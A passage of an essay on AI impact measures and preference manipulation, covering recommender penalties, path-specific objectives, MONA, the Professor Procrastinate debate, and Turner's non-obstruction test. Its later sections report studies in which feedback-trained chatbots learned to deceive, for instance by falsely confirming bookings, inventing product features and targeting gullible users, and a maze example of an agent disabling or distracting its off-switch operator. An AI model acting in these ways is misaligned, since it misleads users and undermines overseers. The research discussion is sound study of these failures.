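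Making an AI plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. For a class of cases with a single irreversible change of preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove that an AI using real-time reward will cause the change if its average reward is higher afterwards and it plans far enough ahead. Suppose giving someone a pill reduces the AI's reward by 20 once, then raises its yearly reward from 8 to 9. An AI that plans for ten years won't give the pill, but one that plans for thirty will. Clickbait, however, brings clicks at once and loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

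### Penalising changes in taste

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built a penalty for this kind of influence. A recommender system chooses what people see in an online feed, usually to maximise engagement. If some tastes are easier to serve than others, a system that plans ahead has an incentive to shift people towards those tastes.

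The researchers represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, u and x, and engagement as the dot product u·x. If both are arrows of length 1 on a dial, engagement is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose a user's preferences have drifted from 130° to 270°, and the user receives an item at 270°. The item scores 1 by the user's current taste but cos 140°, or about −0.77, by their original taste.

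The penalised system adds three scores for each item, one each for the user's current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed while seeing random recommendations. The last set of tastes stands in for "natural" change and serves as a baseline, like the inaction baseline in AUP. To estimate it, the researchers trained a neural network on past recommendations and choices to predict how tastes would develop under a different recommender.

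They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated histories, with systems trained and scored using the users' true dynamics.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | "Natural" tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
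| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term system without a penalty got the most engagement and ended up serving content that its users would originally have rated slightly below zero. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised systems' high sum is less impressive than it looks, because they were trained on it. The system in the last row also shows a hint of lock-in, since its recommendations suited users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28).

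When the researchers trained the long-term systems on the predicted users instead, the penalised system still scored far higher on users' true preferences, at 15.52 against 3.36. The prediction model ranked the two systems correctly but estimated the unpenalised one's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. An operator who relied on the model would have underestimated the harm. The simulation also rewarded manipulation by design, because users with certain tastes chose more predictably. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

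### Removing the motive

A penalty requires designers to say which changes are bad. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to avoid that judgement in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. They give political beliefs as a possible example. Their AI calculates the results of its actions as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default behaviour, so it gains nothing by changing that part.

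In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The modified agent calculates as if the person will still be there after the push, so the short path seems worthless and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls in by accident, the modified agent takes the short path.

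The pill example shows that this differs from judging by old goals. Suppose an AI's reward is the man's expected success, and the AI is considering slipping him the pill.

| How the AI calculates its reward | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| By the man's current goal | 8 | 9 |
| By his old goal | 8 | 1 |
| As if his goal could not change | 8 | 8 |

The first AI has a reason to give him the pill, and the second has a strong reason not to. The third is indifferent, because it calculates as if the pill would do nothing. It would give him the pill if that saved it a little time. The capability reading has the same weakness, because the pill doesn't change V* for any goal.

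Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it seldom do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They also simulated ten types of user and ten types of article, with users growing more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change users' preferences slowed the drift in those preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. Preferences still drifted because accurate recommendations kept showing people the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

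A later method removes motives by limiting how far ahead an AI optimises. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains an agent one step at a time and relies on an overseer's approval to account for the longer term. The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states and rewards, unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. That should remove the motive to persuade someone gradually over many steps. A single step can still change a person, as clickbait does, and approval is a weaker safeguard if the overseer is the person whose goals are changing.

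### A budget for influence

More recent work assumes that AI will influence what people want. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) considers companions and assistants that people talk to for long periods. It asks whether these systems should satisfy a user's present wishes or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit, and notes that legitimate change is hard to separate from undue influence in practice.

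Kanwal and Tran propose an AI that tries to improve a person's well-being within five constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, leave them with too much regret, shift their preferences too far, or add to factual errors that shape those preferences. The fifth constraint is that it should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want, which reintroduces something like the capability reading.

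The limit on shifting preferences comes closest to an impact penalty. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the person's expected preferences at time t with the AI and under a baseline. Kanwal and Tran require

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

Suppose someone's enjoyment of long books would stay at 7 out of 10 without the AI but drops to 6 with it. The gap is 1 every week, so a budget of B = 20 lasts twenty weeks. A lasting improvement in taste would use up the budget just as fast. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline depend on the setting, so designers might compare an educational AI with a human tutor. They describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the size of the gap. With δ_max = 1, a sudden shift of 0.9 is allowed, while a shift of 2 spread over many years is not.

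The pill would break this limit if goals A and B were far enough apart. But it could pass the constraint on regret, because that constraint uses the person's final preferences and the man is content with his new goal. Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of distance measure, baseline and budgets, and they report no experiments. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention suits a system that might manipulate people but gives the wrong answer for addiction, where the person's existing preferences may be causing the harm.

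### Agents that choose their own goals

In these examples something outside the person changes the goal. People also set goals for themselves, and Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, offers a mathematical account of how they might do it. He describes an agent that works on two levels. On the lower level it pursues a goal g, which pays 1 whenever it reaches a particular state. On the upper level it chooses g by the prediction errors it expects along the way. If its value estimates change slowly, the discounted sum of those errors reduces to

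U_g = V_g − V̂_g,

where V_g is the value the agent will really get by pursuing the goal and V̂_g is its current estimate.

In the four-tile maze, reaching the goal tile is worth 0.81 to a walker who takes the best route. A walker who expects only 0.5 has U = 0.31 and a reason to try. Once the estimate rises to 0.81, U is 0 and the walker looks for something else to do. A goal that the walker knows is impossible also has U = 0. The formula therefore gives higher values to goals that the agent can reach but hasn't yet mastered. Gershman argues that an agent gains nothing by deceiving itself, because if it treated everything as rewarding, it would have no prediction errors left to look forward to.

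He supports the idea with experiments on children's play. Researchers fixed pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and some so high that a child had to jump. When they told four- and five-year-olds to get a pencil, most took a low one. When they invited the children to play a game of getting a pencil, the children tended to go for the high ones. If the goal was only to get a pencil, jumping for a high one wasted effort. An AI that protected only a child's existing goals would count much of growing up as damage, because growing up changes a child's goals.

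Gershman also discusses experiences such as having a baby, which can radically change what a person finds rewarding. His upper level applies both before and after such a change, but it provides a common standard for comparing goals only because the model assumes that every goal gives a reward of exactly 1. Gershman says the framework isn't yet a practical algorithm, and that it remains to be seen whether it can predict the goals people choose.

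It also gives no reason to reject the pill. Suppose the values for A and B did share a scale, and that the man expects 8 from keeping people safe and would get 8, but expects 3 from pursuing the house and would get 9. Then U is 0 for safety and 6 for the house. Gershman's more general version gives some weight, α, to value itself and scores each goal as V − (1 − α)V̂. With α = 0.5, safety scores 4 and the house scores 7.5. The house scores higher at every α from 0 to 1, because the formula depends on how well the man will do and how well he expects to do, not on what happens to his aunt.

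## Professor Procrastinate

The anticipation reading detects a low mood. It also detects the effect of a pill that changes what someone wants, as long as we keep judging by the old goal. But a case that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986 suggests that this reading isn't better in general.

Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off, and the review will come very late or never, which is the worst outcome. Only his own habits would stop him from writing it on time. If he declines, someone less suitable will take the job.

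Let accepting and writing be worth 10, accepting and failing to write 0, and declining 6. If he accepts, he has a 10% chance of writing. The expected value of accepting is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so a professor who foresees this declines and gets 6. Now suppose an AI that handles the journal's correspondence withdraws the invitation before he answers, and the book goes to the other reviewer.

| | Before the withdrawal | After it | Change |
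|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Expected result, if he would have declined | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Expected result, if he would have accepted | 1 | 6 | +5 |

The professor loses 4 under the capability reading and nothing under the anticipation reading. An overconfident professor who would have accepted even comes out ahead under the anticipation reading. That reading made cheering up worth 37.35 to the sad person, but it gives no weight to an option that would have gone unused.

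### What an unused option is worth

Zero is a defensible answer, because the professor was going to decline, the same person reviews the book, and nobody's prospects are any worse. But the answer depends heavily on how likely he is to write the review. If the chance is p, accepting is worth 10p, and he does best to accept only when p is above 0.6. In that case, withdrawing the invitation reduces the value of his best option by 10p − 6, which is 3 at p = 0.9. Below 0.6, withdrawing it doesn't change that value. By the same arithmetic, a writing coach who raised his chance of writing the review from 10% to 50% would have no impact, since the professor would still do best to decline.

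A careful forecast should allow for changes in habit. Suppose the invitation stays open for a month, and the professor has a 30% chance of becoming someone who writes nine times out of ten in that time. He would then accept, with an expected value of 9. Leaving the invitation open is worth 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 6 = 6.9, so withdrawing it at the start of the month lowers the expected value by 0.9.

But this figure depends on the AI's opinion of the person. An AI that learned its forecasts from thirty years of broken promises would put the chance of reform near zero and could withdraw the invitation freely. People with the worst records would get the least protection, even though a person who is trying to change may need such options most.

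The capability reading needs no such forecast, just as Berlin's prisoner is locked in whether or not he wants to leave. But it is crude because it puts the loss at 4 whether the professor's chance of writing is 90% or one in a million. An AI would therefore have to be as careful with an option that somebody will almost certainly never use as with one they rely on.

### Should he accept?

Philosophers use the case to ask what the professor ought to do. Possibilists answer that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he can perform over his life. Actualists answer that he ought to decline, because what would in fact happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman. It stresses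 that the two camps can agree that he is able to write the review. They disagree about whether that possibility should count when he decides how to answer.

The dispute can be stated in reinforcement learning notation. Possibilists and actualists both score declining at 6. Possibilists score accepting at 10, which is Q*, the value of accepting and then acting as well as possible. Actualists score it at 1, which is Q^π, the value of accepting and then acting as the professor actually will. AUP calculates its penalty from Q*, so it treats the AI's own later conduct as a possibilist would.

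Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they also thought that the professor ought to accept and then write. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they separate the question of how to value an option from the question of which options to compare. If the question is how he should answer the letter, the options are accepting and declining, and declining is better. If the question is what he should do over the whole period, the options are complete plans, and accepting and writing is best. He can't follow both recommendations. Their defence was that he could still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would never have had a duty to decline.

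This defence needs a definite fact about what he would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) replaces that fact with a high probability of failure, as in the numbers above. Suppose he accepts and, against the odds, writes the review. His chance of writing it was still only 10% when he answered, so he had just as much reason to decline, and he has broken a duty even though everything turned out for the best. The post concludes that he simply ought to decline, and that it would be a happy accident if he failed in that duty and wrote the review. It argues that nobody can act on a reason to perform a whole sequence of acts, because people perform one act at a time. *Probabilism* handles an open future differently, with a position meant to reconcile the intuitions on both sides.

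### Excuses and disasters

Critics object that actualism excuses people from obligations because of their own faults. A conscientious colleague who received the same letter would have to accept and do the work, while Procrastinate is excused because he is unreliable. The Encyclopedia gives a harsher example. A murderer could easily kill no one, but if he kills nobody today he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today he will kill no one else. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today. Actualists reply that ignoring his character would be worse, since sparing today's victim would lead to ten deaths.

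An impact measure based on anticipation has a similar flaw, except that the AI escapes a penalty because of somebody else's faults. Withdrawing the invitation from the conscientious colleague would count as a loss of 4, but withdrawing it from Procrastinate brings no penalty because of a habit he could break.

Critics object that possibilism recommends disasters. In the Encyclopedia's version, the professor has to comment on a student's paper before a job talk, and in one variant his failure to do so leads to the student's death. If that outcome is scored at −1,000, accepting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −899. Possibilism still implies that he ought to accept, because he could accept and then do the work. The capability reading has the same defect. His best result is still 10, so on this reading an AI that quietly sent the paper to someone more reliable would be responsible for a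 loss of 4.

Possibilists answer by distinguishing unconditional duties from conditional ones. The professor ought to accept and write, but given that he won't write, he ought to decline. They also say that a friend who knows the professor won't write should tell him to decline, because that is the best outcome the friend can bring about. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, compares this to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell him to turn right.

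This reply matters for AI because an AI is in the friend's position. The professor's future laziness is up to him, but to anyone else it is a fact about the world, and even a possibilist would let an adviser plan around it. The adviser could persuade the professor to decline or withdraw the invitation. Both leave him with 6, and if he was going to decline anyway, they have the same impact on the anticipation reading. They differ on the capability reading because, until he answers, advice leaves the best result he could get at 10, while withdrawal cuts it to 6.

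Possibilism also has trouble with people who could improve. In an example by Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson, Apathetic Andy can spend the evening playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Whichever he does, he can give his spare money to charity tomorrow. He finds reading Singer tedious, but he will give the money only if he reads him. The best plan that begins with games is as good as the best plan that begins with Singer, so possibilism permits the games. Similarly, a book that turned a selfish man into a generous one would have no impact under the capability reading.

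Some philosophers accept both answers. *Moral Obligations* defends two "hybrid" accounts, each with two moral senses of "ought". A designer could likewise calculate both kinds of loss and penalise the larger one, which would cover both the unused invitation and the low mood. This approach would also penalise the AI that found the student a better reader, so the designer would still have to decide when losing an option is a good thing.

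### What he can secure today

An intermediate view, securitism, counts only what a person can now make sure of. Smith moved towards it in 1978. She had used a broad sense of ability, in which someone can carry out a plan if they can take the first step and, after each step, can take the next. She came to think this sense pointless for moral advice, because a person may be unable to use such an ability today. Her narrower test is whether the person would do the thing later if they wanted now to do it then. In Douglas Portmore's more detailed version, the person must be able now to have intentions and reasonable attitudes that would lead them to carry out the plan.

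The test distinguishes a procrastinator who would put the review off whatever he resolved today from one who would write it if he resolved to, but who can't be bothered and will decline. The table shows what each of them would lose if the AI withdrew the invitation, and what a colleague who will accept and write the review would lose. For simplicity, anyone whose resolution holds is certain to write the review.

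| Person | Loss in best result | Loss in what he can secure | Loss in expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would put it off whatever he resolved | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Would write if he resolved to, but will decline | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Will accept and write | 4 | 4 | 4 |

This seems a fair compromise for the lazy professor, whose option is real even though he won't take it. It works less well for the sad person. If she would work all evening once she resolved to, the best she can secure is 10 in either mood, so cheering up still adds nothing. If her resolutions to work always collapse when she is sad, but she could still make sure she stays in with Netflix, the best she can secure while sad is 1, and cheering up adds 9. The measure therefore picks up moods that make people break their resolutions, but misses moods that only keep people from making them.

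What a person can secure also changes over time. Jacob Ross objects that on Portmore's view, a plan can be permissible today and forbidden when the day comes, because by then the person can secure something better. The professor may be unable to bind himself in March, but on any morning in April he could sit down and write. By this measure, an AI that withdrew the invitation in March would cause no loss, and one that took the work away in April would cause a loss of 4. A designer might try to fix this by counting whatever the professor could secure at each later moment, but that brings back Smith's broad sense of ability. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* defines that sense by an available schedule of intentions from now on. This is close to a maximum over policies, or V*.

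### The red sweet

All these views assume that the professor *can* write. On the traditional account, called the conditional analysis, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried or chose to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) attributes the idea to David Hume, for whom liberty meant that we may stay still or move, whichever we choose. By this test, the professor can write the review because he would if he chose to, but a prisoner can't leave a locked cell even if he chooses to.

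Keith Lehrer published a counterexample to the conditional analysis in 1968. He imagines being offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red balls of sugar. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one, he would take it, so the analysis implies that he can. But he can't bring himself to choose it, and as long as he doesn't, he is unable to touch one.

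Severe sadness may work in the same way. "If she chose to work, she would work" can be true of someone who lies in bed all day unable to choose anything. A designer who adopted the conditional analysis would put her best result at 10 and the gain from recovery at 0, just as for someone in a passing low mood. Gorman (2020), in *Depression's Threat to Self-Governance*, argues that a person with melancholic depression may fail to form the desire she most wants to act on. Slaby, in *Depression als Handlungsstörung*, draws on memoirs and a questionnaire study of British patients to describe severe depression as a paralysing loss of drive and initiative. If they are right, work isn't among such a person's options, and recovery is a gain even on the capability reading.

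Philosophers often cite addicts, agoraphobics and kleptomaniacs as people who couldn't have acted otherwise. Pickard (2013), in *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, argues, partly from how clinicians treat such disorders, that these people keep the ability to do otherwise. Her examples differ from melancholic depression, but they suggest that an AI should not be quick to conclude that a troubled person lacks certain options. If it concluded this wrongly, it could then remove those options without penalty.

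Repairs to the conditional analysis tend to move the problem elsewhere. Donald Davidson replaced choosing with having beliefs and desires that make the act reasonable. The person in Lehrer's example would eat the sweet if he had the desire, but he can't have that desire, and Gorman's depressed person has much the same trouble. A more recent version requires a "practically available" act by which the person would succeed, but doesn't explain why choosing a sweet is available to most people and not to the person in Lehrer's example. On Romy Jaster's account, someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. A good golfer can therefore miss an easy putt and still be able to make it. The account may also imply that a professor who sincerely intends to write but manages it one time in ten lacks the ability. If so, withdrawing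 the invitation takes nothing from him under either reading.

Part of the disagreement comes from a distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which she would have if she were at the service line with a racket and a ball. A severely depressed person may keep her general ability to work but lose the specific ability to do it tonight. Attainable utility is measured from the current situation, so specific ability is the relevant kind.

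### Two senses of "able"

Turner met the same ambiguity in an online exchange about AI systems that pursue the wrong goal. He had said that such a system might still be able to maximise what people want, but that it just wouldn't. A commenter replied that "able" can refer to how far an agent could achieve something across all the universes we think we might be living in, or to how far it could achieve that thing if that were its goal. The commenter, who had read a lot about determinism, tended to use the first meaning and guessed that Turner meant the second, which Turner confirmed.

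For a powerful AI, Turner's sense is almost the same as the capability reading, but for people the two can differ widely. If Procrastinate puts off the review because he would rather garden, giving him the goal of finishing it would get it written, so in Turner's sense he is able to write it. But many procrastinators already want to finish. Giving such a professor that goal changes nothing, and accepting is still worth 1 to him, although V* is 10.

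Lehrer's example is a problem here too. In the counterfactual where the person has the goal of eating a red sweet, they presumably eat one, so they count as able to, even though their aversion prevents them from ever having that goal. Turner's sense of "could" fits his remark that a sad person "could" do plenty of work. But his theory of felt impact is based on what people expect to get, so the professor's lost invitation has no weight in it.

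## A driver heading for a cliff

"What people expect to get" can mean what they themselves expect, or what a well-informed observer would expect for them. The sad person's −28.7 served as both, because the calculation assumed that the person judged the evening correctly. Turner gave an example in which the two differ: a driver is about to go over a cliff but hasn't realised it yet. If the driver keeps thinking, they will realise it, and their estimate of their prospects will fall. A clever AI that protects the driver's own estimate therefore has a reason to distract them.

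The example comes from an exchange around 2020 under TurnTrout's post on world states. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, had asked whether an AI should preserve the prospects people think they have or the ones they actually have.

### Scoring a warning and a song

Suppose the driver expects the journey to be worth 8 but is heading for a cliff, and driving over it is worth −100. If the AI warns them, they stop and turn back. This makes them late, and the outcome is worth 5. If the AI plays their favourite song instead, they sing along and drive over the edge.

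| | Driver's own estimate | Accurate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI acts | 8 | −100 |
| After a warning | 5 | 5 |
| After the song | 8 | −100 |

The warning is a loss of 3 by the driver's own estimate but a gain of 105 by an accurate forecast. The song scores zero on both. Both methods belong to the anticipation reading, because they take the driver's actual behaviour as given, but they differ in whose beliefs the expectation is based on. The capability reading gives no early signal here, because the driver could brake at any moment, so V* stays at 5 until the car is too close to stop.

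The driver's own estimate is the right quantity for explaining feelings, because *Attainable Utility Theory* describes felt impact as a change in beliefs. The warning upsets the driver, but the song doesn't. Using the estimate becomes a problem when a designer tells an AI to keep it high.

Counting later disappointments helps only partly. Suppose the penalty adds up every fall in the estimate, discounted by γ = 0.9 per step, and the driver can still brake ten steps from now. A warning now brings a penalty of 3, while a warning at the last moment brings 3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1.05. If the car goes over one step later and the driver realises, the estimate falls by 108, and the penalty is 108 × 0.9¹¹, or about 34. The AI therefore does best to warn the driver as late as possible, or to say nothing if the harm would never come to light.

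The penalty also depends on the baseline. Turner's driver would have noticed the cliff unaided, so suppose that doing nothing leaves both the estimate and the outcome at 5. The song raises the estimate 3 above that baseline, so a penalty that counts gains as well as losses would discourage it. But if the driver would never have noticed the cliff, doing nothing leaves the estimate at 8, and the same penalty applies to the warning but not to the song.

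Replacing the estimate with an accurate forecast corrects the sign of these changes, but a penalty may still not lead the AI to warn the driver. If the driver would never have noticed the cliff, a penalty on all changes gives the AI a penalty of 105 for saving the driver's life. A penalty on losses alone is zero whether the AI warns the driver or stays silent. To make the AI speak up, the designer has to reward good outcomes as well as penalise damage.

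### Chatbots that learned to mislead

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, draw the same distinction for chatbots. Let EU(s) be the utility a person will go on to get if the world is in state s and they act as they actually will after the conversation. Then

foresight value = the average of EU(s) over the states the person believes they may be in,

hindsight value = the average of EU(s) over the states that an AI's model of the world predicts.

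The driver's foresight value is 8. The hindsight value is −100 if the AI's model includes the cliff.

The researchers tested what happens when a chatbot learns from foresight by training small language models to advise simulated shoppers who couldn't see the products' specifications. A larger model played the shoppers. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the feature they needed scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

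When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their true utility fell below zero. In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three available has it. The chatbot says that two of them do. Buying either one scores −1, whereas an honest answer would have let the shopper buy nothing and score 0.

Liang and colleagues then simulated what happened after each purchase and showed the result to the shopper before asking for a rating. A chatbot that learned from these ratings admitted that no television had 8K, and satisfaction and utility both rose. A study with human participants also found improvements in both. The method works because the model that simulates outcomes isn't given the conversation. That model may make mistakes, but the chatbot can't raise its own score by persuading it to predict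 better outcomes.

A chatbot can also avoid giving bad news by changing the subject. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on approval from simulated users. In one task, a user asks for a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the trip was a good idea, or to ask for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. The last two responses are similar to playing the driver a song, since both change the subject without telling the user about the error.

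The chatbots began as a safety-trained model that rarely misbehaved, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In a therapy task, they learned to pick out gullible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment shows that deception can emerge without anyone intending it, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial products.

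*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about AI systems that learn from people who see only part of what happens. It defines the overestimation error as how far a person's estimate exceeds the true result. An AI shows "deceptive inflation" if its behaviour looks better than the best policy would and produces a larger overestimation error than that policy. Warning the driver has an error of 5 − 5 = 0, while the song has an error of 8 − (−100) = 108 and looks better by 3. If warning the driver is the best policy, the song is therefore deceptive inflation.

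The opposite fault, "overjustification", means sacrificing too much real value to correct a person's pessimism. Suppose a nervous passenger expects 5 from a safe journey that is really worth 8. The AI stops every few miles to prove that the road is sound, which raises the passenger's estimate to 7 but lowers the journey's true value to 7. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what the person sees, and the policy that looks best is not actually the best, the AI must commit at least one of these faults.

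### What an accurate forecast requires

The AI has to know that the road ends and that this driver will brake to give the warning its score of 5. Let p be the chance that there is a cliff. Silence has an expected score of 8(1 − p) − 100p, and a warning scores 5 whether or not there is a cliff, because the driver turns back either way. The warning is better once p exceeds 3/108, or about 2.8%. If one driver in twenty swerves fatally when warned, the warning's expected score falls to 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25, and the threshold rises to about 7.6%.

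An overconfident AI could do a lot of damage with such a rule. If its map shows a cliff where engineers have since built a bridge, it will treat the driver's correct belief as a dangerous mistake. The accurate forecast removes the AI's reason to hide the cliff, but it gives the AI no reason to be honest if a lie works equally well. Saying "There's a speed trap ahead" might stop the car just as reliably, and the outcome would still be worth 5.

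The AI also needs to know what the person values, which it may not be able to learn even with perfect knowledge of their beliefs. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. After a successful installation, the log is the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. People's ratings therefore can't show how they would value each case, and some sets of values that fit the ratings perfectly would favour hiding errors. Even so, taking account of what people could see led to the best policy in three of four small tests, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The usual method never found the best policy.

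### The happiness of ghosts

All these difficulties assume that there is a true outcome to forecast, but Wentworth argued that there may not be one for some of the things people care about. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he describes a person as choosing actions to maximise E[u(X)], where X is the set of variables in that person's model of the world, u assigns a utility to them, and E averages over the person's beliefs. Most of these variables are "latent", meaning that the person infers them from the senses without observing them directly. For example, people infer trees, cars and other people's moods from the light that reaches their eyes.

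People want the latent variables themselves to turn out well. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If the person marks down only the worlds where mass graves appear in the news, the AI may learn that they prefer genocides to go unreported. The driver has the same problem, and the remedy seems to be to aim at u(X) itself instead of the person's estimate of it. This makes sense for the driver, because "the road ahead" in the driver's mind refers to a real road.

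But Wentworth points out that some people care about the happiness of ghosts. Suppose a woman believes that ten ghosts live in her attic, and her utility is the number who are happy. She thinks six of them are. An AI that protects her own estimate of her utility could stage a séance and convince her that all ten are happy, which would raise that estimate by 4.

An AI that forecasts the true outcome might predict every creak in the attic and every feeling the woman will have, but none of those predictions can replace her estimate of the number of happy ghosts. Better information corrects the driver's error because it concerns the state of something that exists. The woman is wrong about what exists, so her utility function depends on a quantity that an accurate model doesn't contain.

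The designer could set the number of happy ghosts to zero whatever happens. The AI could then gut the attic without doing any worse on this goal, although the woman would be horrified. The AI could instead use her model of the world, in which gutting the attic makes six happy ghosts miserable. That seems more respectful, but the same model might predict that the ghosts will put out a kitchen fire, and an AI that relied on it would let the house burn. Wentworth presents this as a general dilemma in which a person's model may predict badly, but their values may be undefined outside it.

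A designer might also look for something real that the ghosts stand for, such as the woman's memories of her family. Wentworth's "pointers problem" is to find what in the world, if anything, corresponds to a variable in somebody's model, and to say what "corresponds" means. He is fairly optimistic about ordinary concepts such as trees. An alien with a completely different picture of the world could still discover them, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

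Even practical concepts can stop fitting the world, as Kaj Sotala illustrated in another comment on TurnTrout's post. American law once gave landowners everything above their land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". When aeroplanes arrived, people had to decide how far up ownership went. Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1946. People had to choose how to extend the concept, because no forecast of where planes would fly could have revealed what "my land" had meant all along. The woman might have to make a similar choice if she stopped believing in ghosts.

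Sotala also suspected that people's deepest values concern feelings, such as feeling safe or loved, rather than external states. If so, the AI would have something real to forecast in the woman's case, but the séance would benefit her for as long as she believed in it, and the song would be harmless to the driver until the last second. Wentworth's view that being tricked into thinking things are great doesn't make them great fits the driver better, though it doesn't resolve the problem of the ghosts.

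### Turner's reply

Turner agreed with Wentworth and added the driver as another problem. He wrote that the formal versions of attainable utility weren't good enough to use as an AI's explicit objective, because researchers were still confused about related questions about agency. He had already told another reader that the theory was descriptive. AUP was meant to avoid this confusion by penalising behaviour that would catastrophically disempower people. An AI under this penalty wouldn't try to empower anyone, but in practice it would leave people able to get what they want.

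AUP avoids the problem with ghosts because it tracks the AI's own ability. The designer doesn't have to translate anyone's beliefs into the AI's model or decide whose forecast of a person's life to use. AUP also removes the incentive in Turner's example, since the AI gets no reward for keeping the driver's estimate high.

The reply works well when deception would bring the AI power. In the version of AUP that penalises gains in the AI's ability to earn its own reward, disabling an off-switch in the maze counted as a gain of 0.729, compared with 0.081 for an ordinary step. If the walker instead spent that step distracting the person who was about to switch it off, and the distraction lasted until the walker reached the goal, the gain would also be 0.729. A penalty heavy enough to deter the walker from disabling the switch would therefore deter the distraction too.

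The penalty protects the driver much less. A music app on the driver's phone gains no power by playing a song, but doing so can still earn it reward if its task is to make the trip enjoyable for the driver. The booking chatbot has a similar incentive. If users give the same rating to a real booking and a false report of one, both raise the chatbot's ability to earn reward by the same amount, so the penalty can't distinguish between them.

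Turner's separation of the theory from the method therefore answers the objection that AUP itself would reward deception, but it doesn't provide a way to measure the harm to the person deceived. Turner mainly wanted to prevent catastrophes, and a penalty on power may be enough for that if he is right that an AI usually has to gain power to cause one. But a driver can go over a cliff without any AI becoming more powerful. A designer who wants the AI to take that into account has to include the driver's prospects in its objective, and methods that do this need a model of what people will do and what they would do if they knew more.

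## Switching on an AI

A designer who wants an AI to protect a person's prospects has to decide which goals count and how well the person will pursue them. In 2020 Turner proposed a test that addresses both questions. An AI is "non-obstructive" if switching it on would leave the person no worse off than leaving it off, whatever goal they might have.

Turner wanted to explain why people should want AI to be corrigible. He defined a corrigible AI as one that lets people change its policy and doesn't manipulate them. Such an AI can still be bad. For example, an AI that hurts one random person each day and otherwise does nothing is corrigible, as long as it lets people switch it off. Turner argued that correction is valuable because it keeps people able to get what they want, whatever that turns out to be, and his test assesses this ability directly.

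### The condition

Turner's simplest example is a game with three endings: pancakes, donuts or dogs. If the AI stays off, the person chooses between donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses among all three and the person has no further move. An AI that always picks pancakes suits someone who likes pancakes best but obstructs anyone who would rather have a dog, and any other fixed pick would obstruct someone else. The AI follows the same policy whatever the person's goal is, but the person's own choices depend on that goal, so an AI can protect many goals at once by leaving the person some control over the ending.

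The formal version uses a human policy function, pol, which takes a goal P and returns the policy this human would follow if they had it. Let S be a set of goals and π_AI the AI's policy. The AI is non-obstructive with respect to S if

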